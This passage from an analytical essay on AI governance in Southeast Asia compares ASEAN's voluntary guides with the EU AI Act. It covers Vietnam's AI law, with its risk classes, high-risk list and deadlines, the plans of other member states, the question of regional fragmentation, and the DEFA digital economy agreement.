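There is slightly more evidence about governments. The Future of Privacy Forum found that one national framework cites the ASEAN guide alongside OECD and UNESCO texts. Another cites the European Commission's expert group, and Indonesia's circular concentrates on national matters. A citation is weak evidence of influence, however. By Fong's count, four member states had their own AI governance policies by June 2024, but Singapore's framework was older than the guide and had helped shape it. She considered implementing all these national guidelines a key challenge and warned that a light-touch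 regional guide could prove ineffective.

The drafting process is another reason for caution. Three sources told Reuters that ASEAN had sent the confidential draft to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Stephen Braim, an IBM vice-president, said the company was pleased that the guide aligned with the voluntary framework of the US standards institute, NIST. Grace Yuehan Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, found no public sign that any Chinese company had received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner.

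ASEAN presents this consultation as a strength, and companies do know things about their systems that officials need to learn. EU legislators also hear from industry. But ASEAN has not published what the companies asked for or what it changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether their input improved or weakened the guide.

Neither guide gives people harmed by AI a remedy. Someone denied a loan by a biased system can complain to the bank, but can go to court only if some other law applies. Fong considers this a gap and recommends more attention to legal recourse after harm occurs. She adds that governments would need stronger courts, regulators and police to make such rights useful, so the wealthier ASEAN members could provide them sooner.

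Not every politician in the region preferred voluntary rules. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said that Manila wanted ASEAN to adopt a legal framework based on Philippine draft legislation. Months earlier, Philippine officials had told Reuters that they feared hasty regulation. Wang links the proposal to the country's outsourcing industry, which makes up 7.5% of the economy. Generative AI could replace an estimated 1.6 million workers in the industry, which gives the Philippine government reasons to regulate that Singapore does not share.

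### What the EU's delay shows

ASEAN officials said in 2023 that the EU was moving too fast, and in 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The delay only partly proves the officials right. They had objected that nobody yet understood the technology well enough, but the EU delayed mainly because its technical standards were late. The EU kept most of the requirements, which suggests its legislators had not changed their minds about AI's harms.

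The delay better supports the argument about capacity. The EU has experienced regulators and well-funded standards bodies, and it still could not prepare in time. Cambodia or Laos would probably have found a similar timetable much harder. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted in DW in 2024 that Southeast Asian policymakers would watch how the EU put its law into practice. One lesson for them is to have the standards ready before setting a deadline, which a government can also do with a binding law.

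EU officials had urged Asian governments to copy the AI Act, but European companies in Southeast Asia asked ASEAN for something much closer to its own voluntary guide. While ASEAN was negotiating its digital economy agreement, their lobby group, the EU-ASEAN Business Council, called for "business-friendly regulations" in its *European Industry Recommendations on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. The council's proposed article on AI did not mention the AI Act. It would have committed governments only to "endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks, with risk-based rules built on industry-led standards. The council took the wording from a digital trade pact first signed by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, and from an agreement between Singapore and the United Kingdom. The council does not speak for the European Commission, however, and a trade agreement is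 unlikely to contain detailed AI rules.

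## National AI laws and the question of regional fragmentation

ASEAN left binding rules to its member states, and some have started writing them. Vietnam is the furthest along. The table shows where the six largest economies stood as of the latest 2026 reports.

| Country | Main instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Thailand | Draft AI act | Still a draft in September |
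| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Due in Parliament in early 2027 |
| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting signature in September |
| Philippines | Separate initiatives by several agencies | No unified approach in June |
| Singapore | Existing laws and supervisory guidance | In use |

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) is the first law in Southeast Asia to regulate AI across the whole economy. It classifies every AI system into one of three risk levels.

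- **High risk.** The system could cause significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to public interests or national security.
- **Medium risk.** The system could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it generated.
- **Low risk.** This level covers everything else.

A provider classifies its own system, as a company would under the ASEAN guide. For a medium- or high-risk system, however, it must keep a file supporting the rating and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting the system into service. If the declaration was wrong, the authorities can order the provider to reclassify the system or suspend its use. Providers of low-risk systems don't have to notify anyone, which gives companies a reason to rate their systems low. The authorities check these systems mainly after an incident or a complaint, so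 they may be slow to notice one that was rated too low.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which confirms that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human control. A registered outside body must assess some of these systems, while providers may assess the rest themselves. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and inform the authorities.

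Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If outside certification is mandatory, they also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Kashyap notes that the regulator may still find it hard to reach a foreign company that ignores these rules, but can turn to the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose to use the system.

The Vietnamese government's draft had a fourth risk level, "unacceptable", according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The National Assembly dropped that level but kept a list of prohibited acts. For example, nobody may use AI to exploit children or other vulnerable people in ways that cause harm, or to create fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. Most of these prohibitions depend on harm or on a breach of another law. The list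 does not mention social scoring, which the EU bans as a practice.

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes Decree 142, in force since 1 May, as the first detailed guidance on Vietnam's AI law, which had already taken effect. The decree requires classification only for AI systems, not for models unless they are part of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A company that only trains a general-purpose model therefore has nothing to classify, whereas the EU AI Act has a separate chapter for such companies.

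Vietnam's list of high-risk systems followed on 15 August. It has 46 entries in six sectors, which the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners summarised in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Thirty-one entries concern transport, and seven concern ethnic and religious affairs, including systems that verify information about ethnicity or religion. Employment is not among the six sectors, so the list omits software that sorts job applicants' CVs, a standard example of high-risk AI in the EU. Tilleke & Gibbins point out that only listed systems face the law's strictest requirements.

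Vietnam's list treats the bank in the earlier loan example differently from the EU Act. One entry covers AI that scores credit and decides on loans "without independent approval by credit officers", so a bank that has an officer approve each loan appears to stay off the list. In the EU, the same scoring system is high-risk whether or not an officer approves the loans, and human oversight is one of the requirements. Vietnam's approach is closer to the ASEAN guide because it gives banks a reason to keep a human in the loop. But a bank whose officers approve whatever the system recommends could also avoid the strictest rules, unless the regulator interprets "independent" narrowly.

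Two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium, Kashyap reports. Vietnam went ahead. The association's complaint was reasonable, since neither the decree nor the list existed yet. But the law already gave systems in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. A moratorium would have lasted until about September 2027, when the 18-month period ends anyway, so it would mainly have exempted new systems and existing ones in other sectors.

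Listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026 must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in the three sectors with more time. They may operate until then unless an authority finds a serious risk. Listed systems launched in the six months after 15 August must comply by 1 March, so a bank that launched a scoring system in October has less time than a competitor with an older one. If neither timetable changes, most of Vietnam's high-risk duties will apply nine months before the EU's main deadline of 2 December 2027.

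### Plans in the other large economies

Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would table the AI Governance Bill early in 2027, and described it as a cross-sector framework that complements existing sectoral laws. Indonesia's government has chosen presidential regulations instead of an act of parliament. The country's banking regulator, OJK, has also issued guidance on how banks should govern AI.

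In the Philippines, several agencies with overlapping mandates are working on AI, according to Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (2026). They point out that AI already affects Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring and public services. The Philippines thus still had no coherent legal framework for AI in 2026, two years after its speaker wanted one for all of ASEAN.

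Singapore has the most experience with AI governance and has not passed a general AI law. Its approach is clearest in banking. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and then published good practices for the industry. A bank that follows them knows what its AI systems do, tests them before and after they go live, and keeps records that MAS can inspect. Kashyap explains that MAS cannot fine a bank for departing from this guidance. But it can consider the bank's conduct when assessing its risk, and scrutinize the bank more closely.

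Singaporean banks know that the institution that wrote their guidance also licenses and inspects them, which is an important difference from the ASEAN guides. The same method would work less well for recruitment firms or online shops, which have no comparable supervisor.

### Adaptation or imitation of the EU Act

Commentators disagree about how much Vietnam took from the EU. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, found "considerable influence" and many concepts taken from the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* also describes a close match, though with more emphasis on digital sovereignty in Vietnam's law.

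By contrast, Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, finds that Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore agree on principles but differ sharply in the scope of their rules, risk classes, institutions, treatment of liability and use of regulatory sandboxes (*Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). None of the four reproduces the EU framework. Liu calls this "selective adaptation": each government recombines shared concepts to suit its own legal traditions, institutions and development plans.

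Liu argues against the strong form of the de jure Brussels effect, which predicts that other countries will transplant EU law into their own. The shared principles are weak evidence for it because ASEAN's guides also match texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, so a government could have adopted transparency and fairness without drawing on the AI Act. Liu also finds that Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia use their AI legislation to build domestic industry as well as to control risk. Vietnam's law, for instance, commits the state to invest in computing infrastructure and support start-ups.

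The two readings can be reconciled. Vietnam's risk levels, conformity assessments and rules for foreign providers resemble the EU Act much more than any set of general principles, so the lawyers are probably right that the structure came from the Act. But Vietnam wrote its own list of high-risk uses, which determines who has to do what. Liu is right if the Brussels effect requires a copy of the Act, but under the looser definition, which requires only that other countries pass similar laws, Vietnam is a partial case. Singapore is not a case under either definition. Thailand and Malaysia have not yet passed their laws and could still change the texts.

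Liu adds that having an AI act is a poor measure of how well a country governs AI. Singapore has capable regulators and many general and sectoral laws that already apply to AI, an arrangement Liu calls the "adjacent-law model". Fong's figures on the rule of law suggest that few other ASEAN members could rely on this model to the same extent.

### Whether different rules amount to fragmentation

ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN governments on economic policy, thinks the region is already fragmented. Its *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* says that only six member states have explicit AI strategies and argues that this divides the region in governance, data protection and ethical safeguards. It adds that inconsistent policies and incompatible datasets hold back innovation and cross-border work.

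For a company selling one product in several countries, fragmentation means conflicting rules, and the number of national AI strategies doesn't show whether rules conflict. A government without an AI strategy has no AI-specific rules that could contradict its neighbour's. Its citizens may be poorly protected, however, and Tupaz and colleagues warn that people will face different levels of protection and accountability depending on where they live. That is a serious but separate problem, and harmonising the rules at a low level would not solve it.

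A company might sell the same credit-scoring system to banks in Hanoi, Singapore and Frankfurt. In Vietnam it must classify the system and, if the system is high-risk, notify the ministry, pass a conformity assessment and keep a local contact point. In Singapore its customer will want test results and advance notice of changes to the model. In Germany it must meet the EU's high-risk requirements from December 2027. The company can do all of this with one product. Complying with Vietnam's requirements would not breach EU law, and the same technical documentation would be useful in all three places.

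It would still pay for three sets of paperwork and for legal advice on which risk class applies in each country. Some of the duplicated work would be necessary even under identical rules because, as Kashyap argues, each bank should test the system on its own customers' language and data.

Outright conflicts are more likely to come from data law than from AI law. ASEAN members disagree on whether companies must store data inside the country, when they may send it abroad and how far the government may inspect it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. If one country forbids a bank to export customer records, a supplier that trains and runs its system in another country has to build a separate local version rather than just add documentation.

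Rivalry between the great powers could split the region further. The Philippines and Singapore take part in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals, while ASEAN's upgraded trade agreement with China provides for cooperation on AI. Liu warns that such alignments could give "trustworthy" AI two meanings. Under ASEAN's guides, an assessor can check whether a system is trustworthy by examining it. A government worried about supply chains may instead judge the system by its country of origin, which a Chinese or American developer could not change by improving its product.

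The evidence so far points more to uneven protection and extra cost than to incompatible AI rules. However, only Vietnam has a comprehensive AI law in force, and other ASEAN governments could still write requirements that conflict with it.

Defenders of ASEAN's approach would say that national variety is intended. Liu regards the guides as a voluntary floor of shared norms on which each country builds its own system, and concludes that this arrangement is working largely as designed. But "floor" overstates what the guides provide, because no court would enforce them and they therefore can't guarantee a minimum to everyone, as a floor in labour law such as the minimum wage does. The guides give ASEAN members a common vocabulary, which will make their laws easier to connect, and leave each government to decide how much protection to provide.

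The spread of data protection laws gives a rough idea of how long AI laws may take to spread across ASEAN. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, Malaysia had a data protection framework by 2010, the Philippines and Singapore by 2012, Indonesia and Thailand by 2022, and Vietnam by 2023. Important differences between these frameworks remain. If AI laws spread at a similar pace, companies will face a mix of binding and voluntary regimes well into the 2030s.

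### What ASEAN is doing about it

Liu sees interoperability as the region's next task and does not recommend uniform laws. ASEAN has several projects that could help, most of them voluntary.

ASEAN created its AI Safety Network by declaration at the leaders' summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, aiming to unlock AI's potential while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network will supply expertise, policy guidance and best practices to existing bodies, including the working group on AI governance. Malaysia plans to host a permanent secretariat, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave 2026 as the launch date.

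Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* classifies the network as voluntary. The network could still be useful if it gets a budget and technical staff. Laos or Cambodia could not easily test a frontier model alone, and regulators that shared test methods could more easily accept one another's results.

ASEAN adopted the Hanoi Digital Declaration in January 2026, alongside a new digital masterplan that runs to 2030. Tupaz and colleagues note that these texts are also non-binding and leave implementation largely to the member states.

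The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is legally binding and enters into force 180 days after the November signing in Manila, which would be in mid-May 2027, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). Governments also have domestic steps to complete, and a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that her country would have to ratify the agreement. Timor-Leste took part in the signing, but its formal accession depends on further procedures, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026).

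DEFA's AI provisions appear modest. When negotiations ended, ASEAN (2026) listed AI as an example of "emerging technologies", one of nine areas the treaty covers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada places AI in a pillar on cooperation that is meant to complement the two guides. Negotiators had largely settled this part by October 2025, well before the rules on data flows and payments, because it was less sensitive and governments could agree on broad principles and cooperative measures. The foundation also expects DEFA to rely more on coordination and training than on formal dispute settlement. The treaty therefore probably requires governments to cooperate on AI but not to ban, test or license anything, and a duty to cooperate is hard to enforce because it is hard to breach.

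*Preparing for DEFA* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, is more optimistic. It compared a preliminary version of DEFA with RCEP, the large Asia-Pacific trade pact, and found DEFA more detailed, and in places more restrictive, in nine areas, including the governance of emerging technologies. Earlier trade agreements hardly deal with AI, however, so DEFA could easily go further than RCEP on the subject. CEIAS also expected Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and, to a lesser extent, Vietnam to negotiate longer deadlines for some commitments.

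DEFA may do more for AI companies through its rules on data. The preliminary text that CEIAS examined included provisions on cross-border data flows and a ban on data localisation requirements, which force companies to keep data inside a country. Such rules could remove the most likely source of real conflict for the credit-scoring company, but their effect will depend on the exceptions. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters that countries ready to open up data flows in particular sectors could do so together, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Other members can join later. This lets some countries move ahead without waiting for the slowest, but for some years it could also add to the differences within ASEAN, as members open different sectors at different times.

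When the Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, its public plans for AI were milder than its earlier idea of a regional legal framework. In December 2025 a foreign affairs official promised to promote the safe, ethical and sustainable use of AI (The Star, *Manila to put ethical AI use on Asean agenda*, 2025). At the summit in May the government proposed an AI hub for small businesses, which the other leaders welcomed (GMA News, *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs*, 2026). ASEAN also signed a binding agreement under Philippine leadership, which treats AI largely as a means of growth. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, describes the agreement's section on emerging technologies as a plan to use AI to encourage innovation and prepare economies for change.

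Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027. Gan named two economic priorities, deeper integration within ASEAN and wider cooperation with outside partners. Cepeda's report of his remarks mentions no plan for regional AI rules. Gan suggested digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the first DEFA projects. Singapore already chairs the working group on AI governance and could use it to pursue common testing methods or documentation without a new treaty.
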